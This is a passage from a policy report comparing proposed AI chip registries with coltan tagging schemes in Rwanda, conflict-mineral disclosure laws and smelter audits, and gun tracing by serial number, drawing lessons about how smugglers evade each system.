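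Suspension from ITSCI mattered less once exporters could get tags from another scheme. Better Mining, a tagging scheme run by the company SLR Consulting, had tried for over a decade to compete with ITSCI and expanded in Rwanda in 2025. Philbert Trading Minerals joined it in November 2025, the same month that ITSCI suspended the company. Space Mining began working with Better Mining in March 2025, seven months before ITSCI suspended it. Traders told Global Witness that both companies bought Rubaya coltan while working with Better Mining.

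Sunrise appears to have continued trading through another company. It stopped exporting after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. At the same time, a new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. The two companies gave the same address in their corporate documents, and the new one started working with Better Mining that month. Neither company replied to Global Witness. A suspended chip reseller could register a new firm in the same way, unless the registry recorded who ultimately controls each company, as *OHGOOD* proposes.

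Buyers could also change suppliers quickly. Traxys, which had bought almost all of African Panther's coltan, received its last shipment from the company five days after ITSCI suspended African Panther in March 2025. Within seven weeks, Traxys was buying from two new suppliers, Rani Mining and Hillside Mining. Rani had never exported coltan from Rwanda before, and a senior Rani representative offered to buy from a Global Witness researcher posing as a Rubaya trader. Traxys denies buying conflict minerals. It says it signed the new contracts before the suspension, traced the ore to specific Rwandan mines and stopped buying Rwandan tantalum in May 2025.

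Better Mining denied having tagged coltan linked to the conflict. It said it checked new members, evaluated their supply chains, monitored in the field, controlled the issue of tags, used traceability documents and continually assessed risk, with third-party audits. It said Global Witness had provided no evidence that conflict minerals had entered its system, and asked for more detailed data. It added that it was still deciding in early 2026 whether to admit Sunrise and had given it no tags.

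These assurances are hard to assess because Better Mining publishes neither its members' names nor the risks it finds. ITSCI publishes both, which is partly why Global Witness could find so much fault with it. Someone comparing the two schemes by their published incidents would wrongly conclude that Better Mining had the cleaner record.

If two schemes operate at the same mine, the mine could also obtain tags for its full output from each and use the spare set for smuggled ore. Because of this risk, ITSCI stopped giving tags in 2025 to several mining companies that had decided to use more than one service, until they agreed on adequate controls. This contributed to the fall in its recorded exports. Official coltan exports outside ITSCI rose from less than 50 tonnes in 2024 to roughly 560 to 720 tonnes in 2025, depending on which official total is correct. ITSCI's stricter controls therefore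 did not stop companies from exporting without it, though the ore they exported was not necessarily smuggled, and some exporters used their own tracing schemes.

Competition between tagging schemes does not have to lower standards. Global Witness thinks a second scheme could have improved tracing, and has accused ITSCI of using unfair means to protect its near-monopoly, which ITSCI denies. For competition to help, the schemes would have to honour each other's suspensions and combine their tonnage figures for each mine. National chip registries would need similar links. Otherwise a reseller barred from one registry could move to another, and a reseller listed in two could report the same chips to both as stock it still held.

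### Rwanda's incentives

Rwanda's 5 per cent tax on mineral exports brings in a fairly modest amount. Boss Mining's exports of at least 150 tons in 2024 were worth $6.6 million, or about $44 a kilogram. At that price, all of Rwanda's official coltan exports that year would have been worth about $105 million and yielded about $5 million in tax. Traders also told Global Witness that they paid the Rwandan government $3 on each kilogram of smuggled coltan. At 120 tonnes a month, that would add a little over $4 million a year.

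The foreign currency probably matters more to Rwanda than the tax. Coltan has been its second-largest export earner since 2023, after gold. Stopping the smuggling would also cut the income of M23, which Rwanda supports with 7,000 to 12,000 troops. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned James Kabarebe, a Rwandan minister, whom it accused of coordinating the export of minerals from Congolese mines through Rwanda.

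Officials at the border could see much of the trade. Before 2025, smugglers mostly used lightly guarded crossings. After M23 captured Goma, smugglers carried coltan openly through the city's border posts. Global Witness watched Rwandan officials record coltan arriving from Congo and found no evidence that they had confiscated any in the previous two years. The mining board did not answer Global Witness's questions.

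Rwanda's government rejects the UN experts' account. Its spokesperson, Yolande Makolo, said their July 2025 report misrepresented the country's security concerns. In *Why fix DR Congo?*, the Rwandan newspaper The New Times accused the experts of misinformation and bias against Rwanda. If the government was confident that its mineral exports came from Rwanda, it could have answered the experts by publishing mine production figures or allowing fingerprint tests.

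In May 2025, mining ministers from the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, an organisation of African states that includes Rwanda and Congo, endorsed a commission to investigate smuggling from Congo to Rwanda. Rwanda objected in a letter to the UN Security Council and again at a ministers' meeting in July. The other ministers held to their decision, and the organisation established the commission on 3 August, according to the UN Group of Experts on the DRC. The commission's mandate covers 3T minerals and gold since 2022, and it may propose measures against exporters or member states. Unlike the Kimberley Process, where one participant can block a decision, the regional body could at least open an investigation despite Rwanda's objections.

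Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they test its origin and grade before export. ITSCI warns that a broad embargo would hurt people in the region who depend on lawful mining, and the Central African Republic's experience lends some support to that warning. The exception for tested ore would partly address the concern, because miners could still sell coltan that is genuinely Rwandan, but only if Rwanda allowed buyers to test it.

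## Mineral disclosure laws and audits of smelters

Much of the coltan that Rwanda exports ends up, as tantalum, in products whose makers must report on its origin under the US Dodd-Frank Act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls mineral tracing under the Act a "useful precedent" because it combines documentation, third-party audits and centralised registries. The paper applies this precedent only to the machines and materials that go into chip factories. Even there the precedent is weak, because most companies that investigate the origin of their minerals under the Act cannot determine it.

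### What the US law requires

Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to reduce armed groups' income from Congolese tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, wrote the detailed rule, and companies first filed under it in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results for more than a decade. Its last review, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), explains that the rule covers companies that report to the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded shares, but only if they make products that need one of the four minerals or pay others to make them.

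Such a company must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether its minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, and report the result on Form SD. If it has reason to believe that they did, and that they may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence by investigating the minerals' source and chain of custody, and whether they benefited armed groups. The company then files a longer report.

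The law doesn't ban any purchases. According to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, a company that discovers it has financed an armed group faces no sanction and only has to report the fact. One of the law's sponsors hoped that consumers and investors would use the information. In April 2014, however, a federal appeals court ruled that forcing companies to declare that their products had not been found "conflict free" violated the companies' right to free speech.

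SEC staff then told companies that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, only seven submitted an audit. Even these audits provide little information about the minerals, because the auditor checks whether the company's investigation was well designed and whether the company carried it out as described.

In 2017 SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the due diligence and the longer report. This guidance does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the full rule. The law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirmed that the relief still applied in May 2026 and that companies still had to make the first inquiry and file Form SD. The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005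 in 2022. Mergers may explain part of the decline, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies do not expect to be punished for ignoring the rule.

The rule may not last. In June 2026 French Hill and Bill Huizenga, chair and vice-chair of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), wrote to President Trump asking him to end the requirements, or at least revise or waive them. They cited a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance.

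### The European regulation and the OECD guidance

The European Union's 2017 regulation covers the same four metals but places the duty on importers of metal and ore, not on the makers of finished products. It applies to conflict areas worldwide. Importers have had to comply since January 2021. National authorities check compliance afterwards, and each member state sets its own rules for infringements.

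Companies under both laws mostly follow guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. Under its five steps, a company should set up internal controls, identify the risks in its supply chain, respond to them, have independent auditors examine the smelters' own checks, and report every year. The European regulation incorporates these steps. The US rule requires companies to follow a recognised framework, and 94 per cent of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023 said they used the OECD's.

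The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) found that the EU's conflict minerals regulation had no demonstrable direct effect in Congo. Interviewees there generally knew about the OECD guidance and the Dodd-Frank Act, but few had heard of the European regulation. IPIS's *EU acknowledges shortcomings of Conflict Minerals Regulation* reports that an evaluation by campaign groups also found significant shortcomings.

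One likely reason is that Europe buys little directly from conflict areas. The EU imported €18.3 billion of the four metals and their ores in 2023, but only about 3.5 per cent of this came directly from countries with areas on the EU's list of conflict-affected and high-risk areas. Congolese ore smelted in China arrives as metal from China. The list also leaves out Rwanda, although the Commission acknowledged reports that smugglers take Congolese minerals there. The list is only indicative, but an importer who relied on it would see no warning about Rwandan ore.

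In October 2025 the European Commission recognised an industry audit programme for the first time, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. EU importers can now use it to show that they meet their obligations, according to the Commission's *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025). A second review of the regulation is under way. The software vendor Z2Data's *How EU Regulations Are Changing 3TG Conflict Minerals Compliance* reports that in June 2026 the Commission invited bids for work to support the review.

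### Why auditors go to the smelters

A Congolese official estimated that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four minerals, and a manufacturer at the other end of the supply chain may have about 1,000 suppliers. Far fewer smelters operate in between. According to Global Witness, eight smelters, six in China and one each in Kazakhstan and Thailand, processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported from January 2023 to September 2025. The smelter is also the last place where an auditor can compare ore with its paperwork.

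A laptop maker, for example, usually has no contact with smelters. It sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire, and they question their own suppliers, and so on up the supply chain until somebody can name the smelters. The laptop maker then checks these names against a list of smelters that have passed an audit. Many answers are missing or unreliable. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers in 2023, 42 per cent said that some had not replied. Some suppliers also list the smelters behind all their products, including ones that had nothing to do with the laptop.

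The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), the industry body whose programme the EU recognised, runs most of the audits. Outside auditors examine a smelter's management and purchasing. If the smelter buys from a high-risk area, it must assess whether the mine named in the papers could plausibly have produced the ore. The auditors review that assessment and the trading links between the mine and the smelter.

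All eight smelters passed audits in 2024 and 2025. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period when M23 held the Rubaya mines. Global Witness found evidence that at least four smelters had probably processed coltan linked to the war. According to their audit reports, two smelters did not buy from high-risk areas, but Global Witness had evidence that both had bought Rwandan coltan during the period under review.

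RMI rejected the conclusion that its audits cannot ensure smelters are conflict-free. It said ore had taken more than 12 months to reach a smelter in at least one case, so auditors might not review some shipments from 2024 and 2025 until 2026. It also said many of the allegations concerned trade from before the conflict escalated. The delay could explain some of the results, but RMI would not identify the late shipment, citing confidentiality.

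A later auditor would still find genuine Rwandan tags on smuggled ore and still could not see what the mine had sold to other smelters. Even an auditor with no stake in the result would be looking at the same papers, so who pays the auditor matters less here than it might elsewhere.

RMI could detect more than any single auditor because its programme covers all eight smelters. It could add up their purchases from each mine and notice when a mine had sold more ore than it could produce. But smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, and some audit programmes do not even tell manufacturers which countries a smelter buys from. The total would also exclude sales to smelters outside the programme, and some smelters have withdrawn from audit programmes, arguing that the US rule does not apply to many of their customers.

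Manufacturers still treat a smelter's passed audit as evidence about the metal. Samsung told Global Witness it had no concerns about its dealings with one of the four suspect smelters, and cited the smelter's audit. Nvidia and other companies report that their supply chains include smelters linked to Rubaya coltan, but this does not show that tantalum from Rubaya went into any AI chip.

### What companies find out

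GAO examined a random sample of 100 filings from 2023. Of the companies that carried out due diligence, an estimated 62 per cent could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The estimate was 67 per cent in 2015 (GAO 2016) and 53 per cent in 2022 (GAO, *Conflict Minerals*, 2022 edition). Each estimate may be off by up to about 10 percentage points, so the figures show no clear improvement.

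The share of companies whose first inquiry reached a preliminary conclusion about the origin of their minerals rose from 49 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2023. But companies often dropped these conclusions after investigating further. In 2023, about 15 per cent of companies initially said that their minerals came from outside the region, and none of those that went on to due diligence still said so afterwards.

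Only 15 per cent of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023 could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, up from about 3 per cent in 2015. All of these companies said that the minerals had not, so no company in the sample reported the kind of purchase that the law was meant to expose, although UN experts were documenting armed groups' involvement in the trade at the time. A chip registry that relied on owners' declarations could reveal just as little about diversion.

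The rule has still changed how companies behave. People in the industry told GAO that the rule made manufacturers learn about their supply chains and gave them a reason to put pressure on smelters. One company reported dropping every smelter that did not meet RMI's standard. Such pressure works best for the largest buyers and is slow when the smelter is several suppliers away.

### Effects on violence and livelihoods

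GAO also tested whether the law had reduced violence. It used monthly data from 2004 to 2022 to compare the territories of eastern Congo that the law was likely to affect most with other territories there, before and after July 2010. It adjusted for lasting differences between territories, for events that affected the whole region in a given month, and for factors such as mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

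The study found no evidence that violence had fallen. It linked the law to a 43 to 95 per cent rise in the monthly chance of a violent event in the average affected territory with gold mines. A separate comparison of Congo's neighbours with other poor countries found that the law probably had no effect on the neighbours.

The rise likely occurred because armed groups moved to gold, which is easier to carry and harder to trace. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the US rule does not cover. Chip smugglers could similarly respond to a registry by switching to chips just below its performance threshold.

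Earlier studies, which GAO summarises, also found harm. Parker and Vadheim (2017) looked at the years before 2013 and found more looting and violence against civilians. Stoop, Verpooten and van der Windt (2018) found more battles as well, in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem (2023) found that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016.

The studies disagree about whether conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Baik and colleagues (2024) found that it became less likely in territories with an average number of these mines, and more likely around gold. GAO generally found no such improvement, except in the territories with the fewest and the most of these mines. Their different starting dates may explain part of the disagreement. Baik and colleagues measured the change from 2014, when companies began to file disclosures,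 whereas GAO started in 2010, when the law passed and buyers began to react. The law may have done harm at first and some good later, once tracing schemes had spread to more mines.

The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO borrowed its method from the earlier work. GAO classified territories as affected by the law based partly on whether they were in one of the three provinces where Congo's president banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011. The ban began two months after the law passed, so this comparison cannot easily separate the law's effects from the ban's. Those provinces also include the areas where M23 later fought. The finding that the law did not bring peace is fairly secure, but the estimates of how much violence it caused are much less certain.

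There is less evidence on livelihoods. Bloem found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that IPIS visited fell by 42 to 51 per cent, and suggested that miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups. The count does not measure how many found other work, for instance in gold. Hill and Huizenga cite a 2014 Washington Post article, based on interviews and visits to four large mining areas, which reported that the law had pushed millions of miners and their families deeper into poverty. However, a 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer.

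Hill and Huizenga use GAO's findings on violence to argue for ending the rule, but leave out GAO's finding that the rule encouraged companies to trace their minerals. They also quote Rwanda's mining minister, whose country had an interest in looser controls, complaining that the law had created an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one.

### Smelters and AI chip makers compared

The AI chip industry has a similar bottleneck, since two American companies design most of the chips and a few factories make them. But a smelter takes in ore from thousands of mines, so its auditor has to judge claims about places that the smelter's staff may never have seen, and mine output is the least reliable figure in the mineral trade. Chip factories instead ship to thousands of buyers, and an auditor can count the chips where they are made, so factory output should be among the most reliable figures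 in a chip registry.

For chips, the uncertainty comes after the sale. An audit of Nvidia could establish that it sold chip 7302 to a server builder, but not that a university still has the chip three years later. A chip law modelled on section 1502 would make Nvidia question its distributors, who would question their resellers, and the answers would probably become less reliable at each step, as they do for the laptop maker. The serial number would help, because inspectors who found the chip in a forbidden data centre could trace it back to its first buyer, which is impossible with a piece of tantalum.

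Governments also have more direct power over chip designers than over smelters. The United States can regulate Nvidia and AMD directly. The SEC's rule does not bind smelters as such, and most of those that handle Rwandan coltan are in China, so US pressure reaches them only through their customers. But a smelter can refuse suspicious ore before paying for it. By the time a reseller diverts a chip, the designer has already sold it and can only withhold later orders, repairs or software updates.

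The comparison with minerals fits some of the factory inputs listed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* better than others. Advanced lithography machines come from a single manufacturer and are few and large enough for inspectors to check one by one. But the list also includes tungsten hexafluoride, a gas made from one of the four conflict minerals. Factories use the gas up, so inspectors would have to compare deliveries with the number of wafers produced. A supplier who left some deliveries off the books could deceive them much as a Rwandan mine deceives a smelter's auditor.

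## Tracing guns by serial number

Guns carry serial numbers, unlike the minerals that a smelter's auditor checks. Police who recover a gun can use its number to trace it from the factory through successive sales to the first retail buyer, and inspectors could do the same with a numbered AI chip. The United States traces hundreds of thousands of guns a year this way, even though federal law forbids a central registry.

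### The International Tracing Instrument

The main global agreement on tracing guns is the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005), usually called the International Tracing Instrument. It covers weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, from revolvers to light mortars. Governments promise to make manufacturers put a unique mark on each weapon, normally the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. The mark should go on a part the gun cannot work without, such as the frame, so that removing the marked part disables the weapon.

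An importing country should add a second mark with its name and, where possible, the year. This can save investigators several steps. Suppose a factory in country A sells a rifle to country B, B sells it to C, and police find it in D. Without import marks, D's police must ask A and then B before they learn that C bought it. If C has marked the rifle, they can start with C, the last lawful importer, which should have the most recent records. The Tracing Instrument calls for import marks only "to the extent possible". The Small Arms Survey (2006), a research group in Geneva, noted that many traces start from the import mark and called the failure to make it mandatory a crucial weakness.

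Governments should keep records indefinitely if they can, and otherwise keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all others for at least 20. Companies that close must hand their records to the state. Even 30 years is short for a gun, since a rifle made in 2006 could still work after its factory record is discarded in 2036. How long records are kept should matter less for AI chips, since few are likely to be worth using after 20 years.

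A government that wants a gun traced sends the other state the gun's markings, type and calibre, and explains why the gun is illicit and how it plans to use the answer. The other state should reply promptly with all relevant information, but the instrument sets no fixed deadline. A state may delay, limit or refuse its answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security. It has to give a reason, but no outside body can overrule the decision.

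Negotiators were still arguing on the last day about whether the instrument should be legal or political, according to the Small Arms Survey. They settled on a political commitment, so a state that ignores a request breaks a promise but no treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), or Firearms Protocol, does bind the states that join it. It is stricter on some points and weaker on others:

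| | Tracing Instrument | Firearms Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Political commitment | Binding on its members |
| Import marks | "To the extent possible" | Required |
| Minimum time for keeping records | 30 years for manufacturing, 20 for the rest | 10 years |
| Removing a mark | Encourages makers to prevent it | A crime |
| Transfers between governments | Included | Excluded |

The exemption in the last row is a serious gap in the Protocol, because government stocks are an important source of weapons for war zones. A binding agreement on AI chips could contain a similar exemption if governments refused to register chips in their own military data centres.

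### What governments report about tracing

At a meeting in New York in June 2026, a UN official said that only 83 governments had submitted a national report on the Tracing Instrument, compared with 120 in 2018 (United Nations, 2026). These figures come from an automatic transcript, which is not an official record and may contain small errors. The decline has not been steady. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 96 reports in 2020, 90 in 2022 and 100 in 2024.

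Many more governments have tracing procedures than report results. The official said that 69 states had such procedures and 54 cooperated with Interpol, but only 22 supplied data on their traces. More than half either collected no data on diversion or kept it confidential.

The share of requests that led to a match rose from 42 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2025, though in some categories it was as low as 6 per cent. The official described the rise as an improvement, but the rate had been higher in the previous reporting period, 2022 to 2023. In that period, 21 states recorded 1,740 requests. Other states answered 1,419 of them (82 per cent), and 1,086 (62 per cent) led to a match. UNODA attributed that result mainly to efficient tracing in Jamaica and Burkina Faso. Because so few states supply data, one or two can move the global rate, and neither the earlier fall nor the recent rise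 is strong evidence of how tracing changed worldwide.

The number of requests has the same problem. Between 2022 and 2025, reporting states sent 400 per cent more requests and received 200 per cent more. Every request has both a sender and a recipient, so the two figures would have risen by the same percentage if every state had reported. This mirror-statistics gap probably exists because many of the states on the other side of these requests did not report.

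Tracing has probably still become more common, because a fivefold increase in requests is large even for a small group of states. The share of reporting states that mark government-owned weapons also rose, from 81 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2026. However, governments report these figures themselves, and those that submit reports may be the ones that take tracing most seriously.

### Erased and missing serial numbers

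The same UN official described a study of guns with removed markings. The study drew on answers from 38 states, interviews with 15 forensic laboratories, and data on more than 11,000 weapons in 28 countries. Of the states that responded, 90 per cent had seized such guns, but a state that seized one counts as much in this figure as a state that seized thousands. Most people who remove serial numbers use simple tools such as grinders and drills. Among these guns, pistols are the most common type worldwide, but rifles and carbines are more common in Africa.

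*Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood, 2023) describes 126 weapons with obliterated markings, mostly Kalashnikov-type rifles, that investigators documented in one country over ten years. In a war, a marking can identify the government that supplied a rifle, so the supplier may have as much reason to remove it as the person carrying the rifle does.

Grinding does not always destroy a gun's serial number. Stamping compresses the metal under the digits, and the stress pattern can survive after the digits are gone. Laboratories can sometimes recover the number with chemicals or a microscope, according to the website AI Analytics. Magneto-optical imaging can do so without damaging the gun, which preserves it as evidence.

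Each government chooses its own method for marking guns. The UN official recommended modern methods, including laser engraving, for durability. According to the transcript of another session (United Nations, 2026), an expert group set up under the UN process discussed a mixed approach in June 2026. Manufacturers would stamp the serial number into the main part mechanically and use lasers or other methods for the other marks. Practices still differ on how deep a mark must be for a laboratory to recover it. AI chips with the built-in key that some registry proposals describe would have an advantage here, because grinding out the key would wreck the chip.

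A person with a 3D printer can make gun parts at home and leave them unmarked, so a trace has no factory record to start from. Some states have responded by making it a crime to share or possess the design files, and the expert group also discussed software that would stop printers from making gun parts. Home-made AI chips are not a comparable threat, because making an advanced chip requires a highly specialised factory. Owners of modular guns can swap parts to change calibre, so one weapon may carry several serial numbers that don't match. Some states want each manufacturer to choose one main part whose number would go into national databases.

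### A US trace from the factory to the first buyer

Suppose police in Ohio find a pistol numbered K4418 after a shooting. They enter its maker, model, calibre and serial number in eTrace, a web system run by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates gun dealers. Staff at ATF's National Tracing Center then contact the manufacturer, which checks its records and finds that it sold the pistol to a wholesaler in Texas.

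The wholesaler's records show that it sold the pistol to a dealer in Indiana. The dealer looks up K4418 in its log of guns acquired and sold, and finds the form the buyer filled in at the counter. The centre sends the Ohio police the buyer's name and the date of sale. Each company in the chain needed to know only whom it had bought the pistol from and sold it to.

ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the centre says that many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers have joined NTC Connect, a free service that lets the centre search their electronic sales records without telephoning them. The centre can search only by serial number, and the records stay with the company.

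A chip registry could use the same design to protect trade secrets. Nvidia and its distributors would keep their own customer lists, and inspectors would look up one chip at a time. The inspectors could choose serial numbers at random and follow each to its last recorded buyer, which would support the random checks CNAS proposed. But they would find it much harder to add up the chips one company held, and an agreement limiting AI development would need that total.

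The centre processed nearly 655,000 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year. ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 640,000 for the year before. Requests grew by nearly 70 per cent over ten fiscal years, according to ATF's *NTC Public Comments Summary and Responses*. In a leaflet defending the centre's work, ATF (2026) says roughly 75 per cent of requests produce a lead investigators can use.

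At that rate, more than 600,000 requests a year would yield at least 450,000 leads. But a lead is often only a name. According to the same leaflet, traces play a critical part in solving "thousands of crimes per year". Unless that means many tens of thousands, only a small share of leads are critical. Tracing can still be worth the cost, because investigators cannot know beforehand which traces will matter.

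### Closed dealers and the ban on a federal registry

Congress banned a federal gun registry in 1986 (Mone 2023, *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*). Four provisions of federal law now prevent one, according to *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons 2026), published by the gun-control group Everytown. Gun-rights groups fear that the government could use a list of owners to confiscate guns.

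The ban is hardest to reconcile with tracing when a dealer closes, because ATF can no longer ask the dealer to search its files. The dealer must therefore send its sales records to the tracing centre within 30 days. Staff there digitise the records and make them searchable by serial number but not by name. ATF can find out who first bought K4418 from a closed shop, but cannot search the records for the buyer's other guns.

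Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, argues that this collection amounts to a national registry in practice, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). The objection has some force, because the files contain buyers' names and only the law and the design of the search system prevent ATF from looking people up. But the collection would make a poor list of current owners, because it includes records only from dealers that have closed and leaves out most later resales.

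ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), proposed in May, would require ATF and dealers to keep these records for either 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely. For records from closed dealers, the period would start when ATF received them, so a sale recorded ten years before a shop closed would stay on file for 30 or 40 years. Manufacturers and importers would still have to keep their acquisition records permanently.

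Whether records are kept for 20 or 30 years affects thousands of traces. PolicyRisk's *ATF Wants Gun Dealers to Trash Records After 20 Years*, a summary of the proposal, reports ATF's finding that including records up to 30 years old raised the success rate from 89 to 94 per cent in 2024, adding almost 10,000 successful traces. A gain of that size implies that the rates cover only about 200,000 traces, probably the ones that involved closed dealers, so they don't contradict the lower figure of 75 per cent for all requests.

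Parsons estimates that the rule puts roughly 50,000 traces a year at risk, far more than ATF's 10,000. ATF's figure covers only the difference between two storage periods for closed dealers' records. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) points out that the rule would also let working dealers destroy old records, which probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates. But Parsons counts traces that the rule "could hinder", which may include some that would still succeed by another route.

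The dispute continued in November 2026 at a House Oversight hearing on ATF's records, which Knighton (2026) covered from a gun-rights perspective in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*. A chip registry would probably face less of this resistance, since most owners of AI chips are companies. But a government worried about trade secrets could also insist on early deletion, and investigators might then lose the records of a chip's earliest transfers.

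### Private resale

A US trace normally ends with the first person who bought the gun from a dealer. Federal law requires licensed dealers to keep records but generally does not require private sellers to do so, although some states have stricter rules. If the Indiana buyer sold K4418 to a stranger in a car park two years before the shooting, the trace would still end with the Indiana buyer.

Police would then have to ask the buyer what happened to the pistol. The buyer might remember the stranger's name, or might claim to have lost the gun or sold it to somebody unknown, and the police would have little to check the answer against. Theft can also interrupt a trace, but dealers have to report thefts and losses to ATF within 48 hours, so a gun stolen from a shop is easier to explain than one that changed hands privately.

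A private sale leaves a record if the parties ask a dealer to handle it. ATF's proposal would introduce a 90-day storage period for these records, according to the agency's summary. A gun used in a crime six months after such a sale could then be as hard to trace as one sold without a dealer. Under the Tracing Instrument, states should keep records other than manufacturing records for at least 20 years, so the 90-day period appears to fall far short.

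When a trace ends at a gun's original buyer, investigators can start there but need other evidence to connect the gun to the person who fired it. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, an emergency trace of the rifle gave ATF the name of its original buyer in the town of Bethel Park. While agents were on their way to interview the buyer, ATF's intelligence staff supplied further information that allowed them to identify the gunman.

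International traces can similarly end at the last lawful importer or at forged export papers. Most proposals for a chip registry would require owners to report every resale. This would close the legal gap in American gun tracing, but a company that sells chips to a forbidden buyer would still have a strong reason not to report the sale. Inspectors could at least question the registered owner, and a company would find it harder to explain missing chips than a private gun owner would to explain a missing gun.

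### Leads, suspicious dealers and guns smuggled to Mexico

Traces are most useful when the first buyer is also the offender. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced the gun he had left behind to its original purchaser, whom the authorities arrested within hours. After a mass shooting in Los Angeles County in January 2023, a search of California's own records for the gun found nothing, but ATF identified the suspect by following the chain of sales. ATF chose these examples to defend its tracing centre, so they show tracing at its best.

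Smuggling cases usually require many traces, because the first buyer is often a straw purchaser, someone who buys guns for another person. In September 2023 an Atlanta-area dealer reported suspicious bulk purchases of military-style guns by young men paying cash. ATF traced about 116 firearms during the investigation. The traces led investigators to other dealers that had sold the same kinds of guns and to more straw purchasers.

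Investigators found that a criminal organisation was smuggling the guns into Mexico for drug cartels. Its head, a Mexican national, ran the operation from a Georgia state prison. Prosecutors charged nine people, and by October 2026 five were serving federal prison sentences. The case began with a dealer's tip, and tracing then allowed ATF to connect sales at different shops, which no single dealer could have done.

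Dealers must also warn ATF of bulk purchases by reporting anyone who buys two or more handguns from them within a period of five business days. A straw purchaser can avoid a report by buying one gun at each of several shops. But if police later recover some of those guns, the traces will show the same name at different dealers, and ATF can compare them with reports of multiple sales. Chip smugglers could likewise split an order among resellers to stay below a reporting threshold, and investigators would need to combine the resellers' records to detect this.

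When Mexican police recover an American gun, a US trace can identify the dealer who sold it and the date of sale. Investigators call the time from the first retail sale to the recovery "time to crime", and it helps them distinguish trafficking from ordinary resale. If someone bought five rifles in March and Mexican police found two of them in June, the buyer probably meant to pass them on. Had police found them 15 years later, the rifles could have had several innocent owners.

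Investigators can also compare dealers. These figures are invented:

| | Dealer A | Dealer B |
|---|---|---|
| Guns sold in a year | 10,000 | 800 |
| Guns later traced after crimes | 40 | 24 |
| Share of sales | 0.4% | 3% |
| Typical time to crime | 9 years | 5 months |

Dealer A has more traces, but Dealer B is the more obvious place to look for straw purchasers. The pattern does not prove that Dealer B broke the law, because the shop may be near the border or smugglers may have deceived its staff. The dealer whose tip started the Atlanta case had also sold guns to suspicious buyers.

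Traced guns are not a random sample of the guns that criminals use. Police in Mexico and elsewhere decide which recovered guns to submit, and they have more reason to send ATF a gun with American markings than one from another country. American guns can therefore make up a larger share of traced guns than of all recovered guns. This bias affects comparisons between US dealers less, because every gun in them came from an American shop.

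Regulators could compare AI chip resellers in the same way, using the time between a chip's sale and its discovery in a forbidden data centre, but they would have far fewer discoveries to work with. The tracing centre gets 655,000 requests a year because police find guns at crime scenes and during arrests and searches. A smuggled AI chip can run for years inside a locked building in a country whose government has no interest in reporting it.

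## End-user certificates for arms exports

Police trace guns after they have been misused, but governments that export weapons also try to prevent diversion beforehand by asking for an end-user certificate. In this document, the buyer states who will use the weapons and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. A chip registry would depend on similar statements from buyers.

### What a certificate contains and how officials should check it

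Suppose a factory in country A wants to sell 2,000 rifles to country B's army. Before A's government licenses the export, an authorised official in B's defence ministry signs an end-user certificate. It lists the seller, the buyer and the final user, describes the rifles, and gives their quantity and purpose. It should also have a unique number, a date, and the official's name and post. If the buyer is a private company, the company signs, and A may ask B's government to confirm the purchase.

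A's officials then need to check whether the certificate is genuine and whether B's army ordered the rifles. They can compare the signature and stamp with known examples, and search earlier applications for the same certificate number, since smugglers sometimes reuse old certificates. A's embassy should also ask the ministry directly, using contact details it has found independently, because a forger can put a false telephone number on the certificate. *Regulating Brokering* (Hunter-Perkins, 2026), a presentation to members of the Arms Trade Treaty, lists photocopies, blank fields and missing identification numbers as warning signs.

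According to the United Nations, 21 states reported in 2026 that they had made progress since 2024 in authenticating end-user certificates. These reports are self-assessments and do not show how often officials contact the buyer's ministry to check a certificate.

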